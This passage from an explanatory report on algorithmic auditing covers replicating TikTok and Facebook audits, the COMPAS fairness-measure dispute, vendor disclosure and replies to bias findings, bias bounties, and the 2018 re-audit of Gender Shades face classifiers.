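Both agreements allowed pymetrics to start correcting any problem before publication and to have its efforts described in the paper. The 2026 paper describes no such efforts and contains no reply from pymetrics or the company that acquired it. As far as this record shows, nobody has announced a fix, so an outside team has nothing to verify yet.

A vendor can look for the problem with existing technology. In 2020, pymetrics said that it checked its models against real applicants and replaced any that failed the four-fifths rule. The company that now owns it could publish those results for each position, including the pass rates and the number of applicants in each group. Employers that have recorded applicants' race can also do the calculation for their own jobs, without the vendor's source code.

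## Judging whether an audit's finding will stand

An audit's finding can be misleading even when its calculations are correct. Another team may be unable to repeat the audit, the system may have changed partway through, the vendor may have treated the auditor differently from its customers, or another reasonable measure may support the opposite conclusion. Both readers and auditors can check for these problems, and auditors can do so before they publish.

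### Repeating the TikTok audits

Early in 2025, researchers at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations, mainly two from 2022 and 2024. Those audits had used simulated accounts to find out which actions most influence what TikTok shows next. The attempt took about nine person-months of work over five months, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025).

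The researchers ran their accounts in pairs. Both accounts scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart, but only one performed the action under test, such as liking videos or following creators. If the two feeds differed more than those of two identical accounts, the action probably influenced the feed.

The original auditors had caused many of the difficulties. One team had published incomplete code, and the other team's link to its code didn't work. The papers left out details such as how long an account watched each video, and sometimes contradicted the code. One audit had followed a sports event that was long over. Some accounts had also spent less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on the others, which could have given TikTok the wrong signals about their interests. Jin and colleagues found that the reports on DNA software also omitted details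 outsiders would need to verify the laboratories' claims.

TikTok also changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study, and each time the researchers had to rewrite their software. It banned five accounts before the study ended and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. They suspect a faulty proxy service was partly to blame, because some accounts appeared to be in the wrong country.

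The researchers discovered another problem only when they used EU privacy law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The records included almost all the videos watched but lacked most of the likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. TikTok's algorithm may therefore have ignored some of the actions the researchers were testing.

In 2025, watching a video had the strongest effect on recommendations, whereas the earlier audits had found that following a creator did. Watching a video four times also had a strong effect in 2025, though the earlier audits had found little extra effect from watching more than 75 percent of one. The share of recommended videos that matched an account's interests did hold up, at about 36 percent, within the earlier range of 30 to 50 percent.

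These reversals could come from flaws in the original methods, a change to TikTok's algorithm, the missing likes and follows, or different videos on the platform, so they don't prove that the first audits were wrong. Chance is a less likely explanation, because Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their own tests within a short time and found no significant differences. Auditors should routinely repeat tests soon after the first run to check whether a finding was a fluke, since a repeat years later checks only whether it is still true.

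Auditors who test an API can send the same inputs again, but those who use simulated accounts never get exactly the same feed twice, so they need to save the videos the accounts were shown as well as the code.

### The Facebook algorithm that changed during the experiment

Even a large randomised experiment can test an unusual version of a product. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook around the 2020 US election with Meta's cooperation. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of users got a feed with the newest posts first, which was compared with Facebook's usual algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed had a 40.9 percent lower share of content from untrustworthy sources.

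However, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm during those three months, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the study didn't report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used a different Facebook dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent around that time. They argue that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the reported difference.

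By a rough calculation, the algorithmic feed's reduction in content from untrustworthy sources might have been 22 percent instead of 41 without the emergency changes. If the newest-first feed's share of such content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have produced a share of about 78 (59 / 0.76). The true correction is uncertain, because the experiment began weeks before the election, the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge in false claims after the election may have masked part of the changes' effect.

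Random assignment made the two groups of users comparable, but it couldn't keep the algorithm the same. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan in advance, couldn't either, because Meta had no duty to register its own changes. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results. Their finding may be accurate for those three months, but it is weak evidence about Facebook's algorithm in normal times.

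Auditors can limit this problem by testing both sides of a comparison at the same time. When Wang and colleagues compared chatbot apps with APIs, their software waited until every session was ready, then sent the same question to all of them within seconds. Auditors can also send the same few inputs every day and watch for sudden shifts in the answers.

Auditors who buy access through a reseller also risk testing the wrong model. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 model services on eleven reseller platforms and flagged 12 as inconsistent with the model the reseller claimed to offer. Ten of the 12 were sold under the names of two expensive Claude models. An auditor who used one of these services might attribute another model's errors to Anthropic.

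### Data that left people out

Errors in a company's data can also mislead the researchers who rely on it. For several years Facebook gave academics data on which links its users viewed and clicked. In September 2021 it announced that it had accidentally left out about half of its US users, those with no detectable political leaning. According to Engadget, the error came to light through a transparency report that Facebook had released the month before.

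Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis on the corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note*. Their estimate of fake news as a share of clicks fell from 10 to 7 percent. Their main finding was that Facebook's data overstated this share because it included only links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times. This finding held, although the overstatement fell from a factor of about four to about three. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was probably not an attempt to flatter the company.

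The data that platforms give researchers can also be incomplete by design. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used one simulated account on TikTok and one on Instagram to collect more than 4,000 recommended posts during two election periods. When they searched for the same posts through the platforms' official services for researchers, they could retrieve about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and 50 percent of the Instagram posts. Meta's service had fully covered only accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta later lowered this limit to 1,000 followers and then to 100. The 100-follower limit would have excluded only 2.5 percent of the same Instagram posts.

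Missing posts can distort a result as well as shrink the sample. Within weeks, only 54 percent of the political TikTok posts were still online, compared with 79 percent of the others. A researcher who collected the posts late would have underestimated how much political material the account had been shown. Some of the figures attached to posts can also be wrong. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes inaccurate video data that probably affected many research projects before TikTok apparently fixed the problem in September 2024.

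Researchers can best protect an audit's finding by using a second source. Before analysing a company's data, they can collect a small sample of what users see and check how much of it appears in that data.

### Vendors that recognise the auditor

Repeating a test doesn't help if the vendor recognises the auditor every time. Godinot and colleagues give a formula for how few answers a vendor must change to pass a fairness test. They assume a worst case in which the vendor knows which queries come from the auditor and which group each person belongs to, and can change any answer without altering the product its customers use. They also assume that a regulator can make the vendor follow a set procedure.

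Godinot and colleagues propose a procedure in which the auditor and vendor first agree on a list of inputs much longer than the test itself. The vendor answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, which would reveal any later change. The auditor then looks up a random sample of the answers using *private information retrieval*, a technique for reading database entries without the database's owner learning which ones. The sample includes some check queries whose honest answers the auditor already has, perhaps from an ordinary account.

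Godinot and colleagues simulated a vendor that needed to hide half of its gap, using seven combinations of dataset and group. With 50 check queries, keeping the sample secret from the vendor raised the chance of catching it from 68 to 90 percent in the best case and from 1.5 to 2.8 percent in the worst, where the smaller group made up only 8 percent of the data.

Detection improved because the simulated vendor falsified twice the share of its answers. It could no longer tell which answers mattered, so to be safe it removed the whole gap instead of half. The longer list does not itself explain the improvement, because the chance of detection depends on the share of answers falsified, and a vendor can falsify more answers on a longer list without increasing that share. The hidden sample mainly removes the vendor's certainty that it will pass. A vendor willing to accept roughly even odds of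 failing could falsify the same share as before and would be no easier to catch.

University teams, which usually can't impose such a procedure, can wait to announce an audit until they have collected the data. They should also consider how easily the vendor could fake a good result. A vendor that recognises a paired-input test can give both inputs the same answer. On a speech test, the vendor would need an accurate transcript, so it would have to use a better model or pay someone to listen.

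### COMPAS and the choice of measure

Sometimes both sides accept the data but disagree about what to calculate. IBM and its auditors got different error rates because they treated uncertain answers differently. Pooling results across jobs can hide a gap in one of them. The TikTok study's result also depended on the measure. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds from different countries were only about a tenth as similar to each other as feeds from within the US. On a lenient measure, similarity was about 65 percent between countries and 80 to 90 percent within the US.

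The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), found that the tool made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants.

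| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Of those labelled medium or high risk, charged again | 63% | 59% |
| Of those not charged again, labelled medium or high risk (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those charged again, labelled low risk (false-negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. A Black defendant who was not charged again was almost twice as likely as a white one to have been labelled medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, emphasised the third row and argued that the tool was fair because it was *calibrated*, meaning that people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. ProPublica replied that calibration served the judges who used the scores, but that defendants wrongly labelled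 as future criminals would see the tool very differently.

Both sides calculated their own measure correctly. The measures conflict because the *base rate*, the share of people charged again, differed between the two groups. Suppose that in each group, a tool labels 60 percent of future reoffenders as high risk, and 60 percent of its high-risk labels are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
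| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Don't reoffend but labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, but people in group A who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to receive one. In general:

false-positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *f*)

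If a tool's false-negative rate and the share of its high-risk labels that prove correct are the same for two groups, but the groups' base rates differ, then its false-positive rates must differ too, unless it makes no false-positive errors. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) sets out this conflict for labels, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores.

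*Inherent Trade-Offs* also shows that calibration conflicts with giving both groups the same average score when their base rates differ. The impact ratio used in hiring belongs to this third kind of measure, because it compares outcomes without accounting for who deserved them. In Broward County, COMPAS gave the favourable low-risk label to 41 percent of Black defendants and 65 percent of white defendants. That ratio of 0.63 would have failed the four-fifths rule if the rule applied to courts.

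Researchers still disagree about which measure should decide whether a tool is fair. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false-positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. One reason to doubt the measure is that it depends on who is in the data. If the police also brought in 300 low-risk people from group A, and the tool labelled them all correctly, the group's false-positive rate would fall from 40 to 25 percent (200 / 800), even though the tool would treat everyone else as before.

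Calibration has its own weakness, because it is checked against records of who was charged again, not who committed another crime. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can predict charges equally well for both groups and still overstate the danger that Black defendants pose.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partly reconciles calibration with equal error rates by requiring the first of the scores and the second of the high- or low-risk labels. Its method removed the difference in error rates on the COMPAS data while keeping the scores calibrated. But if a tool does this by using a different cut-off for each group, two defendants with the same score can receive different labels, which some people would consider unfair.

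ProPublica's dataset included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error changed the share of risk labels that proved correct but had little effect on ProPublica's main figures, the false-positive and false-negative rates.

The finding stands that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was more likely to rate Black defendants as high risk. Whether this makes COMPAS unfair depends, as Vadlamani and colleagues put it, on how the auditor specifies the criteria, and the data can't settle that choice. Auditors should choose their main measure before seeing the results, explain why it suits the decision and publish enough counts for readers to calculate other measures.

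### What each method can show

The table ranks four common methods from 1 (strongest) to 4 (weakest), assuming auditors do each one well. "Cause" means whether a particular feature, such as a name, changed the result, not which part of the system responded to it.

| Method | Cause | Real-world effect | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set audit | 3: recording or photo quality may differ between groups | 3: measures real errors, but often outside the product people use | 1: anyone with the test set can send it again |
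| Paired-input test | 1: only one feature changes | 4: the inputs are often invented and the decisions have no consequences | 2: the inputs are reusable, but answers may vary at random |
| Simulated accounts | 2: accounts can differ in one feature, but their feeds drift apart | 2: tests the live product with artificial users | 3: content changes and platforms ban accounts |
| Vendor records | 4: applicants or users differ in many ways at once | 1: covers real decisions about real people | 4: other teams need the vendor's permission |

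## Telling the vendor and reading its reply

An auditor with a solid finding has to decide when to tell the vendor. Security researchers face the same decision when they find a software flaw, and many follow a procedure called *coordinated disclosure*. They report the flaw privately, give the vendor time to confirm and fix it, and then publish. The delay lets the vendor protect its users before attackers learn about the flaw, and the planned publication gives the vendor a reason not to ignore the report.

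### The Gender Shades timetable

Buolamwini and Gebru used a version of this procedure. They finished testing in May 2017 and sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii that December. They removed the companies' names, so none of the three could see which results belonged to a competitor.

| Date | Event | Days after notice |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2017 | The auditors send the paper to the vendors | 0 |
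| 9 February 2018 | The *New York Times* reports the results, and the published paper names the companies | 52 |
| 23 February 2018 | IBM releases a new version | 66 |
| 24 February 2018 | The auditors present the paper at a conference | 67 |
| 26 June 2018 | Microsoft releases a new version | 189 |
| 27 June 2018 | Megvii releases a new version | 190 |

When the study came out, Buolamwini presented its finding together with IBM's reply, which gave the company's own results for its updated product.

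### How long to wait

A 90-day wait would have been long enough for IBM's new version to come out, but not the other two. If the auditors had waited for all three, they would also have delayed the publicity, which may have prompted the later releases.

A long delay before publication is harder to justify for an error gap than for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit once it is public. Publishing an error gap mostly informs customers, and the software keeps misjudging people while the auditor waits. An error gap can take longer to fix, because the vendor may have to collect new data and retrain a model.

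A better reason to give the vendor notice is to catch mistakes in the audit. Amazon, for example, objected that outside testers had used an outdated version of its software. An auditor and a vendor can settle that kind of objection before publication. A few weeks should be enough for the vendor to raise it and the auditor to rerun part of the test.

Some researchers give no notice. *Privacy Washing* (2026), which looked for contradictions in companies' privacy policies, named companies without telling them first. Its reasons were that the policies were public and that the findings were only candidates for experts to check. It says notice and time to respond would be appropriate once experts had confirmed the findings. The first reason is sound, since any reader can look up the policies, but the second is weaker because a company is more likely to be able to correct an unconfirmed finding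 than a confirmed one.

A vendor that knows about an audit can change its system's answers or threaten a lawsuit, so auditors should finish any repeat runs before they give notice. They should also set the publication date themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators working inside AI companies, describes a possible contract clause that would let the company block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. A university team that uses only an API does not need to accept such a clause.

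### What to share and what to keep back

The vendor needs enough detail to reproduce the problem. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need to know which model and version a report concerns, where the user was, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. An auditor reporting that error rates differ between groups should also send the test dates, the settings, the number of inputs and errors for each group, and examples of the errors.

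The Gender Shades auditors did not share their test images with the companies or the public before the repeat audit in August 2018, which made it harder for a vendor to train its model on the test. But the paper described how to rebuild the collection from parliamentary websites, and IBM built its own replica.

If the auditor withholds the whole test set, the vendor's engineers can't examine the inputs that went wrong, which makes the errors harder to fix. As a compromise, an auditor with recordings of 100 speakers could give the vendor 20 speakers' recordings and keep the other 80. If the error rate later fell from 35 to 10 percent for the shared speakers but only to 30 percent for the rest, the vendor would probably have tuned its system to the recordings it was given. The auditor should divide the set by speaker rather than by clip, because a model trained on some clips of a person may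 do better on that person's other clips.

### New versions and disputed findings

IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced new versions of their gender classifiers. They claimed better results for groups defined by both skin type and gender, and a re-audit could test those claims. Both companies emphasised more varied training data, but they didn't give enough detail for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from the data.

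A vendor announcing a fix may also leave out how it made the fix. In response to the problems Gender Shades exposed, IBM built a new collection called Diversity in Faces from openly licensed Flickr photographs. The people who uploaded them had not agreed to their use in face recognition.

Microsoft also set up a committee on AI ethics in March 2018, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency in May. These steps may have influenced later products, but an outsider can't trace a change in an error rate to either one.

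Amazon instead disputed the method of the audits that tested Rekognition. A dispute can be more useful to readers than a promise, because it often contains specific claims that testers can check by rerunning the audit on the current version or at the threshold the vendor recommends. Amazon also cited an internal test but gave no error rates, so readers could not evaluate it. A few companies go beyond argument, as X did when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

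### Promises and silence

The 2020 study of speech recognition by Koenecke and colleagues named five vendors and drew much vaguer replies. Google told a reporter that fairness was one of its "core AI principles" and that it had worked on variations in speech for several years and would continue, according to The Verge's *Personal voice assistants struggle with black voices, new study shows* (2020). IBM said that it "continues to develop, improve, and advance" its language and speech technology, without mentioning Black speakers or the error rates.

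Amazon, Apple and Microsoft did not immediately respond to The Verge. Only Google replied in time for Scientific American's *How Speech-Recognition Software Discriminates against Minority Voices*, and it gave the same sentence about having worked on the problem for several years.

The researchers ran their tests in spring 2019, almost a year before publication, so the vendors might already have updated their systems. The researchers also couldn't find out whether Siri or Alexa used the technology they had tested, because the companies don't disclose this, according to Stanford's announcement of the study. A vendor could have answered both questions by naming the version it was now selling and the products that used it, without revealing how the model worked. Koenecke suggested that the companies use the study as a preliminary benchmark and keep testing their systems against it. Neither Google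 nor IBM took up the idea in its quoted statement.

A company may update its system even if it says little about the audit. Megvii was the least responsive of the three vendors in Gender Shades, at least in English, though it may have said more in the Chinese press. It still released a new version one day after Microsoft did. Companies that weren't audited may also respond. The chief executive of Kairos, a small face-recognition company that Gender Shades had not tested, wrote a public article in response to the study.

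### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2020 users noticed that the photo-cropping software on Twitter, now X, seemed to favour white faces. In one widely copied test, they posted tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview appeared to show McConnell whichever end he was at. Twitter later asked outsiders to find more problems.

Twitter apologised and made a commitment that outsiders could check. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), the company's own paper, records that in October 2020 Twitter promised to rely less on the cropping algorithm. The company tested a change on a small group of users in March 2021 and released it to everyone in May. The new design let users post photographs in standard shapes and preview them first, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023).

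Later in 2021 Twitter held a *bias bounty*, a contest that pays outsiders to report bias, as a bug bounty pays them to report security flaws. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), entrants received the cropping model and its code and had one week to find harms beyond those in Twitter's own analysis. They had to submit code that reproduced the harm, and four judges scored entries partly on how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. Five winners shared $7,000.

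Releasing the model let entrants check Twitter's analysis, which few vendors allow. But critics pointed out that Twitter had chosen a fairly unimportant algorithm that it had already partly withdrawn, while the systems that ranked posts and targeted advertisements stayed closed. Twitter also did not reward the users who had first raised the problem. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, objected that giving more points for harms that affected more people discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as transgender people.

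Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounty programmes in late 2024 and found just five, all run by American organisations. Only Twitter had held one for its own AI tool. The US Department of Defense offered $24,000 for finding biases in an open-source language model, and the winner found that the model discriminated against pregnant women. Companies may avoid bounties because they fear appearing to admit bias or having to check many poor reports.

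### What a reader can check

A reply is easier to check if it commits the company to something specific. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a developer state which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible and when the work should be finished. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would give companies a set opportunity to correct a problem or dispute the finding, with documented reasons. The assessors would then retest the system and check whether the correction had caused new errors. Both proposals are for assessors who have the company's cooperation, but a university team can ask for the same information when it sends its findings.

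| What the vendor claims | What would let a reader check it |
|---|---|
| A new version works better | Its name and release date, and the number of inputs and errors for each group before and after |
| The auditors used the wrong settings | Documentation from before the audit that recommends other settings, and each group's results at those settings, including inputs that got no answer |
| Internal tests found no gap | How the company built the test set and defined the groups, with the counts for each |
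| The company is working on the problem | A target error rate, a date and the name of the responsible team |
| The feature is no longer available | The date, the products affected and whether existing customers keep access |

Vendors can provide nearly all of this without disclosing their code or training data. A company might reasonably refuse to publish a test set that contains customers' recordings, but it could still publish the counts.

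### Where to send a report about bias

An auditor may struggle to find anyone at the company to tell. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 5 percent accepted reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, although such problems made up 41 percent of the publicly reported incidents involving vendors in the sample. One of these vendors was the travel company Skyscanner, whose policy includes an example query for "AI Bias Testing". Some vendors may accept such reports without advertising it, and news coverage probably exaggerates how common these incidents are compared with security breaches that companies repair quietly.

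The largest companies' reward programmes don't fill the gap. OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty in March for safety problems that don't count as security flaws, such as an attacker taking control of a user's AI agent. Bias isn't listed, though OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An auditor would often struggle to meet the second condition, because there may be no single step that closes an error gap.

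Google excludes problems with a model's content from the AI reward programme it launched in October 2025. Google said a security and abuse programme was not the right format for such problems and asked people to use its products' feedback tools instead, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

Google has a point about rewards, since a biased answer would be hard to price. But a feedback tool is a poor way to report an audit. It suits a user who has seen one bad answer, whereas a 3-point gap between two groups of job applicants may appear only after thousands of answers that each look reasonable alone. Other vendors exclude problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. An auditor can reproduce a difference in rates by repeating the whole test, but not by resending one input.

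Companies also differ in how soon they promise to respond. Piao and colleagues found a commitment on response time in 65 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 31 percent of those that didn't. Some companies set a limit such as 90 days, while others promised only to reply as soon as possible.

Longpre and colleagues propose a standard report that researchers could send to many organisations at once. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI companies, security agencies and public databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The researchers also found little evidence that AI companies passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. An auditor who found a problem in five companies' products would therefore have to fill in several different forms.

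Their system, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and about two dozen optional ones. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, then sees only the questions that apply. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to selected AI companies, security agencies and databases. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it automatically. Following an earlier proposal from 2025, FLARE-AI covers all kinds of flaws, so researchers could use it to report bias.

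OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several organisations have agreed to connect it to their own systems. So far Longpre and colleagues have tested only whether researchers can fill in the form, not whether it leads companies to fix more flaws. A common form would save auditors time, but it would not stop a company from rejecting reports about bias.

### What companies write to buyers and investors

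Vendors also describe their products in documents for customers. More than 300 public bodies in the United States use the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about how a vendor built and tested its AI system. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees.

Many vendors explained clearly what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 named a measure, such as the word error rate, without giving a figure. Some vendors that did give results reported a figure nobody could interpret, such as 90 percent accuracy in "internal testing". None reported a result on public test data, so a buyer couldn't compare two products or repeat a vendor's test.

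The form's purpose partly explains these answers. The coalition of public bodies behind it publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable register, and vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they used the forms to attract customers. Vendors also had legal and competitive reasons to withhold information. The coalition mainly checks whether forms are complete, not whether they are accurate. Some public employees found the forms useful for starting a conversation. A buyer also has more power than an outside auditor to insist on an answer. For example, a city could refuse to sign a contract until the vendor supplied error rates for each group and described the test that produced them.

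Companies have a stronger duty to be accurate when they write to investors. Those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, which are the ones a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues compared these filings with 1,901 incidents in which AI had caused harm in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They used language models to sort the incidents and filings by type of risk, then checked whether a company had mentioned an incident's type of risk before it happened and in the next filing after it.

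For half the incidents, the company did not mention the type of risk in its filings before or after the incident. In another 845 cases, the company mentioned the risk both times, and the wording usually stayed the same or changed only in general ways. Only 23 incidents, about 1 percent, led to a revision that referred to the particular technology, product or harm. After a fatal crash, for example, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in its July 2022 filing.

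The 1 percent figure slightly understates how often companies responded in writing. Where a company had never mentioned the risk, it had no earlier passage to revise. Companies also reported 33 other incidents themselves. Counting both revisions and these reports, companies responded specifically to 56 of the 1,901 incidents, or about 3 percent.

Companies were especially unlikely to add the risk of discrimination to their filings after an incident. In 82 cases of discrimination, the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and it did so afterwards in only one. General warnings have become more common, however. Before 2024, filings omitted the relevant risk for 85 percent of incidents involving discriminatory or toxic treatment of a group that caused no direct economic loss. Since then, they have omitted it for 3 percent.

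These figures don't measure how often companies fix their products. A company can repair a model without mentioning it to investors, or add a warning about bias and leave the model unchanged. The incidents also come mostly from news reports, not academic audits, and five large companies account for 76 percent of them. Allmendinger and colleagues could not study OpenAI or other companies that don't file with the commission. An auditor who reads a large listed company's filings is still unlikely to learn what the company did about a particular finding.

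## Testing again to see whether the system improved

If a re-audit uses the same inputs, settings and method of counting errors as the original test, any difference in results should come from the product or from chance. Auditors need a more ambitious design to find out why the product improved, or whether it also improved for people outside the test.

| Part of the re-audit | What it helps to rule out |
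|---|---|
| The original inputs, settings and error count | A change in the test that looks like a change in the product |
| A second run within days | Random variation |
| New inputs of the same kind | Tuning to the original inputs |
| Vendors that the first audit left out | Improvement across the whole industry |

Auditors also need to save the system's answer to each input, because error totals don't show which answers changed. In the message-sorting example, errors on 100 messages from second-language speakers fell from 18 to 9. If the new version fixed 10 old errors and made 1 new one, McNemar's test gives (10 − 1)² / 11 = 7.4, above the usual cut-off of 3.84, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if it fixed all 18 and made 9 new errors on messages it used to sort correctly, the result is (18 − 9)² / 27 = 3.0, which is below the cut-off.

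Commercial products do change in this way. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same inputs to commercial AI services several times between 2020 and 2022. The accuracy of IBM's speech service on recordings of spoken digits rose from 74.7 to 78.0 percent between 2020 and 2021, while 20.6 percent of its answers changed.

### The 2018 re-audit of Gender Shades

On 21 August 2018, outside testers retested the Microsoft, IBM and Face++ systems on the parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades. All three companies had released new versions between 66 and 190 days after the original auditors notified them. The testers added Amazon, which was promoting its product to police, and Kairos, whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit.

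| Product | Darker women mislabelled, 2017 | Darker women mislabelled, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 (points) | Error gap, 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 22.5 |

These are verified fixes. Each product's overall error rate also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the gaps did not close merely because results got worse for other groups. IBM's fix was partial, since its new version still mislabelled about one in six darker-skinned women.

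The testers, like the original auditors, left out faces for which a product returned no label. This probably made Microsoft's results look slightly better than they were. Its error rate for darker-skinned women was 1.52 percent. Among all 271 of these women, four errors would give 1.48 percent and five would give 1.85 percent. Four errors among 264 women would give 1.52 percent, which suggests that the product gave no label for the other seven or so. Counting those as errors would raise the rate to about 4 percent, still far below the original 20.8 percent.

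### Whether naming the companies caused the improvement

In August 2018, the three companies that Gender Shades had named had an average error gap of 7.3 points, while Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9. This looks like strong evidence that naming works. But the named companies might have improved anyway, so the comparison should be between changes in the gap, not between gaps on one date:

effect of naming = fall in the named companies' gap − fall in the other companies' gap

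The average gap of the named companies fell by about 22 points, from 29.6 to 7.3. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on the portraits in 2017, so the change in their gap is unknown.

| Assumed average gap of Amazon and Kairos in 2017 | Fall by August 2018 | Fall left to attribute to naming |
|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 0 | 22 |
| 35 points | 8 | 14 |
| 45 points | 18 | 4 |

The assumption of 45 points is hard to believe. It would mean that the two products had mislabelled nearly half of the darker-skinned women, little better than guessing. The worst gap Gender Shades found was 34.4 points. If Amazon and Kairos started at about that level, the calculation still gives a large effect from naming companies.

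The calculation also assumes that all five companies would have improved equally if nobody had been named. But they differed in size and customers, and IBM released its new version so soon after being notified that work on it may already have been under way. Kairos is a poor comparison because it knew about the study. If that prompted it to improve its product, the calculation would understate the effect of the audit as a whole. With only five companies, one company's release schedule could change the result considerably.

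Other evidence supports the auditors. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. But that group also had the most room to improve. Microsoft's error rate for lighter-skinned men, for example, was already zero.

A future audit could avoid the missing measurement by testing a few extra vendors from the start. The auditor could keep those vendors' results private until the re-audit, but their customers would be uninformed until then. A less troubling option is to start measuring many vendors regularly before anyone plans an audit.

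### How much services change anyway

Chen and colleagues tested services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others on tasks such as recognising speech and labelling photographs. Performance changed over time in more than 60 percent of the 63 combinations of service and test set.

*Did the Model Change?* (2021) compared results from April 2020 and April 2021 and found that accuracy changed by more than 1 percentage point in about a third of 36 combinations of service and dataset. Most of those changes were between 1 and 3 points, and some services got worse.

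Among the services in Chen and colleagues' data, those that read emotions from faces, including Microsoft's and Face++, are the most similar to those in Gender Shades. Overall accuracy changed by no more than about 3 points between 2020 and 2022 in any of the 12 combinations for this task. The 2018 re-audit found improvements of 18 to 30 points for darker-skinned women. Routine updates are therefore less likely to explain the 2018 results, although overall accuracy on a different task in later years is only a rough guide.

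Systems can also change a lot when no audit obviously explains the change. Google's accuracy on the spoken digits rose from 30 to 54 percent in a year, but its accuracy gap between speakers with American, French and German accents grew. A vendor that announces a more accurate version has therefore not shown that it has narrowed the gap.

### Fixes that work only on the test

A vendor can also make its product better at the test without making it much better for people outside the test. This risk was small in August 2018, when the Gender Shades auditors had not yet shared their portraits. It was larger by April 2021, when Qiu, Albiero and colleagues published new results for Amazon and Microsoft in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*

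Qiu and colleagues tested both products on the parliamentary portraits and on a large set of mugshot-style photographs. They also tested an open-source classifier they had trained without the portraits. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women in the portraits and for African-American women in the mugshot-style photographs.

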